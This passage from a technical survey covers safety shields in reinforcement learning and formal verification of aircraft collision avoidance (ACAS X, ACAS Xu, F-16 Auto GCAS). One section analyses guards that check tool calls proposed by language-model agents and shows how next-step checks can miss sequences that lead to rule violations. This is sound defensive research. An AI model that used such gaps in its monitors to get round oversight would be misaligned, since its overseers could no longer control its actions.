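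In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) studied how much of this safety remains when the shield is removed. They used a version of the computer game Snake in which two snakes compete to collect apples of their own colour. A snake can also win by cutting off its opponent, so avoiding every risk is not always the best strategy. With a 15-step lookahead, the shield prevented every loss by collision during training.

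In 100 test games, a simple learner trained with the shield won 96 times, while one trained without it won 54 times. The shield stayed in place for this test, so the 96 wins result from the policy and the shield together.

They then trained neural networks with two sets of rewards. One encouraged a snake to collect apples and keep its distance, and the other encouraged it to attack. Some of the shields also penalized the learner for every action they blocked, even if the learner had not proposed it. All the shielded learners performed better during training than the unshielded ones. But when the final policies ran without a shield, most of those trained with one were less safe than those trained without one. This was true even of learners that had been penalized.

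A likely reason is that a shielded learner hardly ever enters a dangerous situation. It gets a penalty for the action that would lead there but no practice in getting out. An unshielded learner gets this practice by losing many games. The experiment supports the earlier argument that a shield has to stay in place after training. It also means a policy trained behind a shield may be a poor candidate for a certificate, because the prover would have to show that the policy is safe without the shield.

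### How many choices a risk-limited shield allows

Heck and colleagues tested shields that accept some risk. They measured the shielded agent's risk and the shield's permissiveness, defined as the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. They used four models: a slippery corridor, a device that has to serve requests before its battery runs out, and two drone deliveries. Each model was tested with a greedy agent that ignored safety, a cautious agent and a random agent, under three limits on total risk, for 36 combinations.

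The table shows the results for the greedy agent in the smaller drone delivery, where its risk without a shield was 24 per cent. The zero-risk shield allows only the safest actions. The per-action shield is the variant of the δ-shield that limits the difference in risk. Heck and colleagues build the logged shield from a log of choices.

| Limit on total risk | Zero-risk shield: choices allowed | Per-action shield: choices allowed | Per-action shield: actual risk | Logged shield: choices allowed | Logged shield: actual risk |
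|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.7% | 21.1% | 0.1% | 21.8% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 20.7% | 21.1% | 0.1% | 25.9% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 20.7% | 100% | 24.0% | 65.6% | 20.0% |

The per-action shield ranged from blocking almost every action to blocking none. The risk exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. The worst case was the greedy agent in the battery model, where the shield allowed every choice at all three limits. Even with a permitted risk of 1 per cent, the agent failed with a probability of 48 per cent. The theorems on accumulated risk show that such failures are possible, and in these experiments they occurred in ordinary test problems.

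The logged shield stayed within the limit every time and was usually the most permissive of the safe shields, but it also interfered with agents that needed no correction. The cautious agent in the smaller drone delivery had a risk of only 1.4 per cent without a shield, yet with the limit at 5 per cent, the logged shield blocked about 15 per cent of the agent's choices.

What the shield allows depends on its log, most obviously for the random agent in the same model. Even when the limit was 20 per cent, the logged shield allowed this agent no more than the zero-risk shield did. This is probably because a random agent rarely repeats a flight, so permission for one history is almost never useful again. The version without memory of the run raised the allowed share from 72 to 81 per cent.

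Memory had the opposite effect for the greedy agent. With the limit at 20 per cent, the memoryless shield allowed 24 per cent of the agent's choices, while the logged shield allowed 66 per cent. Which shield is more permissive therefore depends on how regularly the agent behaves as well as on the environment.

Heck and colleagues also tested the version that starts without a log and grows between runs. It was usually almost as permissive as the logged shield, but in the last row of the table it allowed 54 per cent of choices, compared with 66 per cent for the logged shield. The study did not measure how much reward the additional permissions brought.

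### Running time, memory and data

A shield that decides in advance which actions are safe is usually fast once it is running. Heck and colleagues ran their prototype on a single processor core. The zero-risk shield answered between 2,200 and 2,900 queries per second, including the time spent simulating the environment, and the shield that grows between runs answered at least 700. The logged and growing shields used up to 432 megabytes of extra memory, while the zero-risk shield used at most 11 megabytes.

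These figures come from models with 15 to about 87,000 states, for which calculating the lowest achievable risks took less than a second. The growing shield also slows down in proportion to the length of a run. The construction needed a moderate amount of experience, since most of the logged shields allowed nearly as many choices after 40,000 steps as they ever would.

Calculating risks while the agent runs avoids the need to analyse every state, but it limits how many steps ahead the shield can check. In the Snake game, Könighofer and colleagues start each calculation when the snake enters a corridor, so that the result is ready when it reaches the next crossing. They timed 200 calculations for each look-ahead distance. Up to 17 steps, even the slowest took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was below a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. The time grew exponentially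 with the distance, and at nearly 30 steps the worst cases took minutes.

For comparison, they cite Jansen and colleagues' earlier shield for a similar game, which looked ten steps ahead and took about six hours to compute. That computation covered every state in the model, while the one second in the Snake experiment covers only the next crossing. Computing each answer as it is needed is better for an agent that will visit a small part of a very large world, but computing them all in advance is better for one that must act immediately wherever it is.

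Könighofer and colleagues do not guarantee a maximum calculation time, so their method requires an agent that can safely wait, as a robot at the end of a corridor may be able to but an aircraft cannot. They recommend looking further ahead than the distance between two neighbouring decision points, but no finite look-ahead guarantees that the agent will avoid dead ends.

When designers do not know the transition probabilities, they also have to pay for data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields in two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world with bombs and the game Pac-Man:

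- a shield that knew the true probabilities
- a shield that treated estimated probabilities as exact
- a robust shield that used intervals and knew which transitions were possible
- a robust shield that used intervals and had to find out which transitions were possible

The last three learned from between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state.

Learners using the shield that treated estimated probabilities as exact often earned high rewards even when they missed the required level of safety. The robust shields met that level whenever the researchers could build them, but in a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples didn't provide enough data to do so. With more samples, rewards under the robust shields approached those under the shield built from the true probabilities.

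The safety measurements in this study are coarse. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, so one violation changed the measured rate by almost 7 percentage points, and the results are averages over only three random seeds. This is enough to reveal a shield that fails often, but not to confirm a risk of 1 per cent. Confidence that the risk is that low has to come from the proof based on the intervals.

### What a simulator with a known model can show

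In most of these experiments, the simulator follows the same rules as the model used to compute the shield. Pranger and Könighofer even generate the model automatically from the simulated environment, so the two always match. If a zero-risk shield then prevents every violation, this confirms that the programmers implemented the theorem correctly. It provides almost no further evidence that the shield would be safe in a real environment, because the experiment assumes that the model is accurate, which may not be true there.

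Such experiments are more informative about what the theorems leave open. A simulation can show that a collision shield leaves a blinded robot moving back and forth until time runs out, or that penalties fail to make a learner safe without a shield. It can also measure how many of an agent's choices a valid shield blocks, although the numbers may differ for another task.

Two of the studies give the shield incomplete information. Kim and colleagues limit what their robot can see. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues hide the true probabilities, but they collect their samples in the same simulator they later use for testing, so they do not measure what happens when the simulator is wrong.

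Another limitation is that the models are small. TempestPy needs an explicit list of states, which restricts it to small state spaces, and the largest model that Heck and colleagues used describes a drone on a map of 21 by 15 cells. Such models can describe real tasks if designers can omit everything irrelevant to safety. The experiments do not test how well people can do this for a particular real system, since the researchers designed most of the environments themselves.

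### Do guards for language-model agents look ahead?

A language-model agent receives a task in ordinary language and carries it out by calling tools, for example to read a file, run a program or send a message. Developers often place a guard between the model and the tools. The guard is an action check because it examines each proposed call before the call takes effect. It can be another language model, a hand-written program or a combination of the two.

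*VeriGuard*, by Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), adds formal verification to such a guard. Before the agent starts, the system clarifies what the user wants and turns it into a precise specification. A language model then writes a program that decides which actions are acceptable. The system tests this program and uses a formal verifier to prove that it meets the specification, revising it until it passes. The verified program then checks each action the agent proposes before the agent carries it out.

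The paper calls this program a policy. In work on guards, the word often means a set of rules about which actions are acceptable, much as in Schneider's "security policy", rather than what it means in control theory and reinforcement learning. A proof about such a policy applies to the guard, while the agent remains an unverified language model that may propose any action.

Suppose the user allows e-mails only to colleagues. The verifier can prove that the guard rejects every address outside the company. This is valuable because a guard written by a language model could easily mishandle an unusual address. The proof does not show that the agent will send the right document or finish its task. And if the specification leaves out a way of sharing files, the guard can be provably correct and still let the files out.

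The guard looks ahead only if its specification requires it to. If the specification describes only which single actions are acceptable, verification produces a guard that reliably checks the next action. For the guard to look ahead, the specification would have to require that every approved action leave the agent able to obey all the rules afterwards. The verifier would then need a model of what later tool calls can do.

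Checking actions one at a time can leave an agent unable to follow all its rules. For example, an office agent must not send any message after reading the personnel file, and it must send a confirmation within ten minutes of starting a payment. The agent starts a payment, then reads the personnel file before sending the confirmation. Neither action breaks a rule, so a next-step check approves both. But now the agent will break the first rule if it sends the confirmation and the second if it doesn't. Shutting the agent down does not help, because the confirmation would still miss its deadline.

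A guard that sees the record of earlier actions, as StepSafe's monitor does in part, can make the same mistake. The guard can see from the record that a payment is waiting for confirmation, but it must also work out that reading the file would make the confirmation impossible. A language model used as a guard might notice this in one case and miss it in another, and its approval doesn't show which happened.

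For these two rules, designers could compute a reliable look-ahead check. The model needs to record only whether the agent has read the file, whether a payment is waiting and how much time is left. The deletion procedure removes the states in which the agent has read the file and a payment is waiting. The resulting shield stops the agent from reading the file until it has sent the confirmation, and from making new payments after it has read the file. Designers must also know which tool calls could read the file. If they are unsure about a call, they have to assume it does, which makes the shield more restrictive.

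This approach becomes much harder when a rule concerns the effects of an agent's actions on websites, other programs or people. The designers of the shields described above had a list of states and possible transitions, or at least a simulator to estimate them. Nobody has a comparable list for everything a general software agent can do, though short lists for particular rules may still be possible, as in the office example.

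An ordinary test may not show whether a guard looks ahead. If every harmful outcome in the test follows directly from one recognisable action, such as deleting a database, a guard that checks only the next step can get a perfect score. To distinguish the two kinds of check, the test needs cases like the payment and the personnel file, where each action is acceptable alone but their order leads to a dead end. It should also include the same actions in a harmless order, because a guard that always blocks access to the file would otherwise appear to look ahead.

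Some guards try to predict violations several steps ahead. *Pro2Guard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) converts records of an agent's past behaviour into a Markov chain. Each state summarises a situation, and the probabilities describe which state is likely to come next. During operation, the guard calculates the probability that the agent will eventually reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if that probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

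The guard and a shield both look ahead, but a shield checks whether the agent could still stay safe if it chose its actions well. The guard's Markov chain contains no choices, so the guard estimates the risk that the agent will become unsafe if it keeps behaving as it did in the records. The estimated risk may therefore be high for a careless agent that still has many safe actions left, and a low estimate may no longer apply after the developers change the model or its instructions.

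The car from the earlier sections shows where this matters most. Suppose the records come from a careful driver who never accelerates above speed 3. They contain many visits to (9, 3) that all ended safely, so the estimated risk there is low. If a new driver accelerates to (5, 4), the car is in a dead end that is missing from the records. A shield would have blocked the acceleration because its model describes what the car can do, including moves no driver has tried.

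## Evidence from aircraft collision avoidance

The experiments described so far ran in simulators. Engineers built the three aviation systems below for use, although only the first was in service when its evidence was collected. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System flies on F-16 fighters and takes control shortly before the aircraft would crash. ACAS X, which advises pilots how to avoid other aircraft, was still in development when researchers compared its decisions with a proof. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft, and researchers verified neural networks that were an early prototype of it.

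### Safe and safeable advisories in ACAS X

Large passenger aircraft carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began ACAS X as a complete redesign of it. ACAS X tells pilots to change or keep their vertical speed, with advisories such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", and reports "clear of conflict" if no action is needed. Its designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process (MDP) and computed a table that scores each advisory in each situation. The scores penalise collisions heavily. They also penalise advisories slightly, because pilots would not accept a system that interrupted them too often. The table is a fixed policy, optimised for its average result but not proved safe.

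In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked out the conditions under which each advisory prevents a collision, then compared the table with them. They defined a collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

Suppose an aircraft in level flight meets another head-on at the same height, and ACAS X tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. In the model, the pilot accelerates upwards at 0.25 g or more until the aircraft reaches that rate. Gaining 100 feet this way takes up to 5.6 seconds. If the aircraft approach each other at 1,000 feet per second, the advisory is certain to work only if they are at least about 6,100 feet apart when the pilot responds. This distance corresponds to the car's braking distance. A pilot who takes five seconds to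 react needs another 5,000 feet, even if the aircraft stays level until then.

Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover to show that no collision occurs as long as every advisory meets its condition. The proof assumes that the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed and that the pilot's own aircraft changes only its vertical speed. The conditions use symbols instead of fixed numbers for speeds, accelerations and delays, so they also apply to later versions of the table. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) points out that all the models in this analysis rely on the definition of the region where an advisory is safe.

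An advisory is safe in this sense if the pilot could follow it forever without a collision. The designers of ACAS X found this condition too strict. When two aircraft are still far apart, ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if the danger grows. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore introduced a weaker condition in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016). An advisory is safeable if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe.

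The test for whether a climb advisory is safeable first calculates the lowest and highest paths the aircraft could take while the pilot follows the advisory for a few seconds. It then applies the strongest climb advisory from the end of the lowest path and the strongest descent advisory from the end of the highest path. The original advisory passes if either continuation is certain to keep the aircraft clear of the intruder. The later advisory serves as a fallback, much as in the check against a fallback policy.

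The test can reject an advisory that ACAS X could have corrected. It requires a single later advisory to work for every path the aircraft might take, whereas ACAS X can wait and choose one based on the path the aircraft actually takes. The theorem guarantees safety only while every advisory passes the test, and Jeannin and colleagues did not formally prove that a passing advisory will always be available. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) later found conditions under which a pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents the collision, even if the intruder makes its own decisions.

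### What the comparison with the table found

The researchers examined run 13, a development version of the ACAS X table with 648,591,384,375 grid points. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the condition but another advisory would have met it. In the 2015 study, which tested whether advisories were safe if followed forever, 2.3 per cent of the points were counterexamples when pilots took three seconds to respond.

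The other 97.7 per cent included points where no advisory met the condition, so not all of them were safe. The 2016 study counted these unresolvable points separately and found between 10 and 14 billion, depending on the assumptions about the pilot. It also found about 15 billion counterexamples among the 196 billion points where no advisory was yet in force, or between 7 and 8 per cent of them.

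ACAS X could resolve many of these counterexamples by issuing another advisory later. The safeable test removed most of them. For each of 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration, between 32 million and 899 million remained, at most 0.14 per cent of the grid. The grid includes many rare situations and is finer where aircraft are close together, so this share is not the probability of a collision.

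A lower count of safeable counterexamples can also be a sign of worse safety. When Jeannin and colleagues assumed a slower response from a pilot who otherwise hardly changes vertical speed, the count fell from 266 million to 32 million, but the number of unresolvable points rose from 11.0 billion to 11.6 billion. They say the count fell because fewer situations still had an advisory that could have helped.

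In one counterexample, ACAS X issues an advisory after which no later advisory can prevent a collision in the model. The intruder is 300 feet above the pilot's aircraft and 1,500 feet away horizontally. Both are descending, the intruder faster, and they approach each other horizontally at only 90 feet per second. ACAS X advises the pilot to maintain the descent. The pilot responds after five seconds, and a second advisory can take effect two seconds later. By then the strongest descent is too slow to stay below the intruder, and it is too late to climb above it. An immediate advisory to climb would have prevented the collision.

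Waiting can be just as harmful. In a case from the 2015 study, an intruder 1,000 feet above and 150 feet away horizontally is descending at 3,000 feet per minute, and the table returns "clear of conflict". If the pilot happens to start climbing, one second later even an instruction to descend at 1,500 feet per minute cannot prevent a collision. The example is borderline, because the aircraft end up 99.84 feet apart vertically and the limit is 100.

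In other cases, ACAS X created a new danger. A pilot was climbing steeply and would have passed through the intruder's height well before the two aircraft met. The table's advisory was "do not climb", and levelling off put the aircraft on a collision course. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to poor estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began to improve those estimates. The developers had found a similar case through simulation, so discovering this kind of error did not require a proof.

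The comparison covers only the grid points, not the states between them. In flight, ACAS X interpolates the scores of neighbouring points, so the advisory with the best score inside a cell may not be the best at any of its corners. The comparison also leaves out sensor errors, turns, additional aircraft and the corrections ACAS X makes to its scores during flight.

Jeannin and colleagues discussed with the developers how to build the proved conditions into the system. One option was to give unsafe advisories prohibitive scores when computing the table. Another was to check each final advisory against the conditions during flight and replace it if it failed, which would make the conditions a shield. The second option gives stronger guarantees when the model's assumptions hold, but it adds another component to the aircraft.

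### Single outputs of the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu avoids collisions by turning left or right. Its original table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about storing it on certified aircraft hardware, so developers explored replacing it with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same height. It takes in the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict".

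Katz and colleagues used their solver, Reluplex, to test ten properties of these networks. Each property concerns a single run of a network, from one set of inputs to one set of scores.

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores well enough | 45 | Held for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 |
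| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never reports "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Held for all |
| The advice is consistent in a particular region, such as a strong right turn for a near intruder from the left (four properties) | 1 for each property | Held for all |
| If the height difference is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
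| If the height difference is large and the last advisory was a weak left turn, the network repeats it or reports "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed |

The 35 failures were acceptable behaviour, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The failure in the last row was a real discrepancy between the network and the original table. Simulations had already revealed it, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. Some proofs were slow, and the 41 successful ones for the first property took about 110 hours in total. The solver also used rounded arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues could not guarantee that the results were sound, though they kept the rounding errors small.

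Even proving all ten properties would not show that the aircraft avoids collisions. A network may always advise a turn when an intruder is directly ahead, but the turn may come too late or a later advisory may reverse it. To rule this out, a proof has to cover the aircraft's motion and the networks' advisories throughout an encounter.

### Following the networks through an encounter

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole set of 45 networks together with the motion of both aircraft. They made five favourable assumptions:

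- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
- The pilotless aircraft also keeps a constant speed and receives a new command every second.
- Weak turns change its heading by exactly 1.5 degrees per second and strong turns by 3 degrees.
- The sensors make no errors.
- The aircraft obeys every command immediately and exactly.

The method works backwards from the collision. It divides all possible collisions into about 1.27 million groups and calculates where the aircraft could have been one second before. It then runs the networks to find which of these earlier states produce the command that leads to the collision. These steps repeat until no earlier states remain or the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the range of the networks. In the second case, the search has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

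They round each state to a grid before passing it to the network, which keeps the number of runs finite. A proof therefore covers the rounded system, not the original one. The rounding may also cause a collision that wouldn't happen in the original system, so they replay any collision with the original networks.

The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one case, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but could not get out of the way in time. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range so the turn can begin earlier. In another case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into danger. Average collision rates can hide such cases, since a system that prevents many collisions may still cause a few.

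A third collision happened after 159 seconds. A few seconds earlier, the networks had switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles describe the same direction but are very different numerical inputs to a neural network. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision. The problem is easy to miss when testing single outputs, because the harm comes from the combination of two successive commands.

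They then looked for conditions under which the system is safe, and proved that if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the rounded system never collides with an intruder at any of the speeds they considered. The proof took 32 minutes. At speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they again found a collision using the original networks, so a proof of safety for one range of speeds is little evidence of safety in the range next to it.

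Earlier researchers had proved a simplified version of the system safe for two fixed speeds, 200 and 185 feet per second, using 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran's method proved the larger networks safe at the same speeds in about a minute, again with rounding. The collisions happen at other speeds, so they do not contradict these proofs.

Random simulation found only some of the dangerous cases. With both aircraft at the same height, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced an average of 17 collisions. When the height difference was shrinking, the average was 0.07. In 150 million encounters at the same height, no collision involved an aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, although the backward search had found a collision at 882 feet per second. Developers had also tested the original networks on 1.5 million encounters, which were drawn from more realistic flight patterns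 and included sensor noise.

The collisions are strong evidence against this prototype because they happened under ideal conditions, so bad sensors or slow responses cannot explain them. They do not show that a later version of ACAS Xu has the same faults. Likewise, the proof for fast aircraft does not cover an intruder that turns, and it checks for collisions only once per second.

### How the F-16 system decides when to take over

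The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects pilots who are about to fly into the ground, often because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the US Air Force began installing it on F-16s in September 2014. It was still in use when the US Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) showed a technician working on its components.

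The system works like a check against a fallback policy, which is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up at about five times the force of gravity. During flight, a computer keeps predicting the path this manoeuvre would take and compares it with a stored terrain map. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control and carries out the manoeuvre.

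A simplified calculation shows why a fixed minimum height would not work. An aircraft diving at speed v and angle γ loses about R(1 − cos γ) of height while it pulls up, where R is the radius of its curved path. For this manoeuvre, R is roughly v²/(4g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 800 feet per second, R is about 5,000 feet, so the aircraft loses some 670 feet pulling out of a 30-degree dive and about 2,500 feet pulling out of a 60-degree dive. If it first needs a second to roll upright, it loses another 700 feet in the steeper dive. A limit high enough for steep dives would constantly interrupt pilots who fly low on purpose.

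Fighter pilots often have to dive towards the ground and pull up late, so needless interventions could make the system unacceptable or even dangerous. The developers therefore ranked its requirements: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, then prevent collisions. Waiting until the manoeuvre is about to become impossible serves the second requirement, because an alert pilot will normally have pulled up before that point. A programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in the first save, during a steep attack on a ground target, the system engaged "at the very last possible second". Defence Blog reports that pilots can also override the system.

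Acting so late leaves little room for error. If the map shows a ridge as lower than it is, or the aircraft responds more slowly than predicted, the manoeuvre may start too late to avoid a crash. A larger safety margin would reduce this risk but cause more needless interventions. The manoeuvre also makes the aircraft safe only temporarily, because if the pilot remains unconscious, the aircraft may descend again and need another recovery.

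### What the record of saved pilots can establish

The Air Force Research Laboratory, in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Neither count has a date, so the difference may only reflect when each was last updated. EurAsian Times, in *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*, also reports three saves of F-22 fighters.

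The most convincing cases involve pilots who lost consciousness under high acceleration. The Air Force Safety Center described two of them to Popular Science, in which the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped recover the aircraft. They could not have started the pull-up while unconscious, and at those heights a fast, steep dive leaves only a few seconds before impact. It is harder to know whether a conscious pilot would have reacted in time.

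The same record cannot show how often the system fails. The Air Force Research Laboratory states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of fatal crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Even 11 successes in 11 emergencies would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 76 per cent. Confirming a rate of at least 98 per cent at the same confidence would take about 149 emergencies without a failure. A count of saves also leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent, so it is not enough to establish even the 76 per cent rate.

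Flight records and closed-loop proofs therefore cover different risks. The F-16 record includes real pilots, sensors and aircraft, but only in the emergencies that occurred. Bak and Tran's proof covers every encounter within its speed limits in which the intruder never turns, including encounters nobody has flown. To look for dead ends in the F-16 system, investigators would need data on every activation and every crash, and an analysis of the states from which the pull-up fails.
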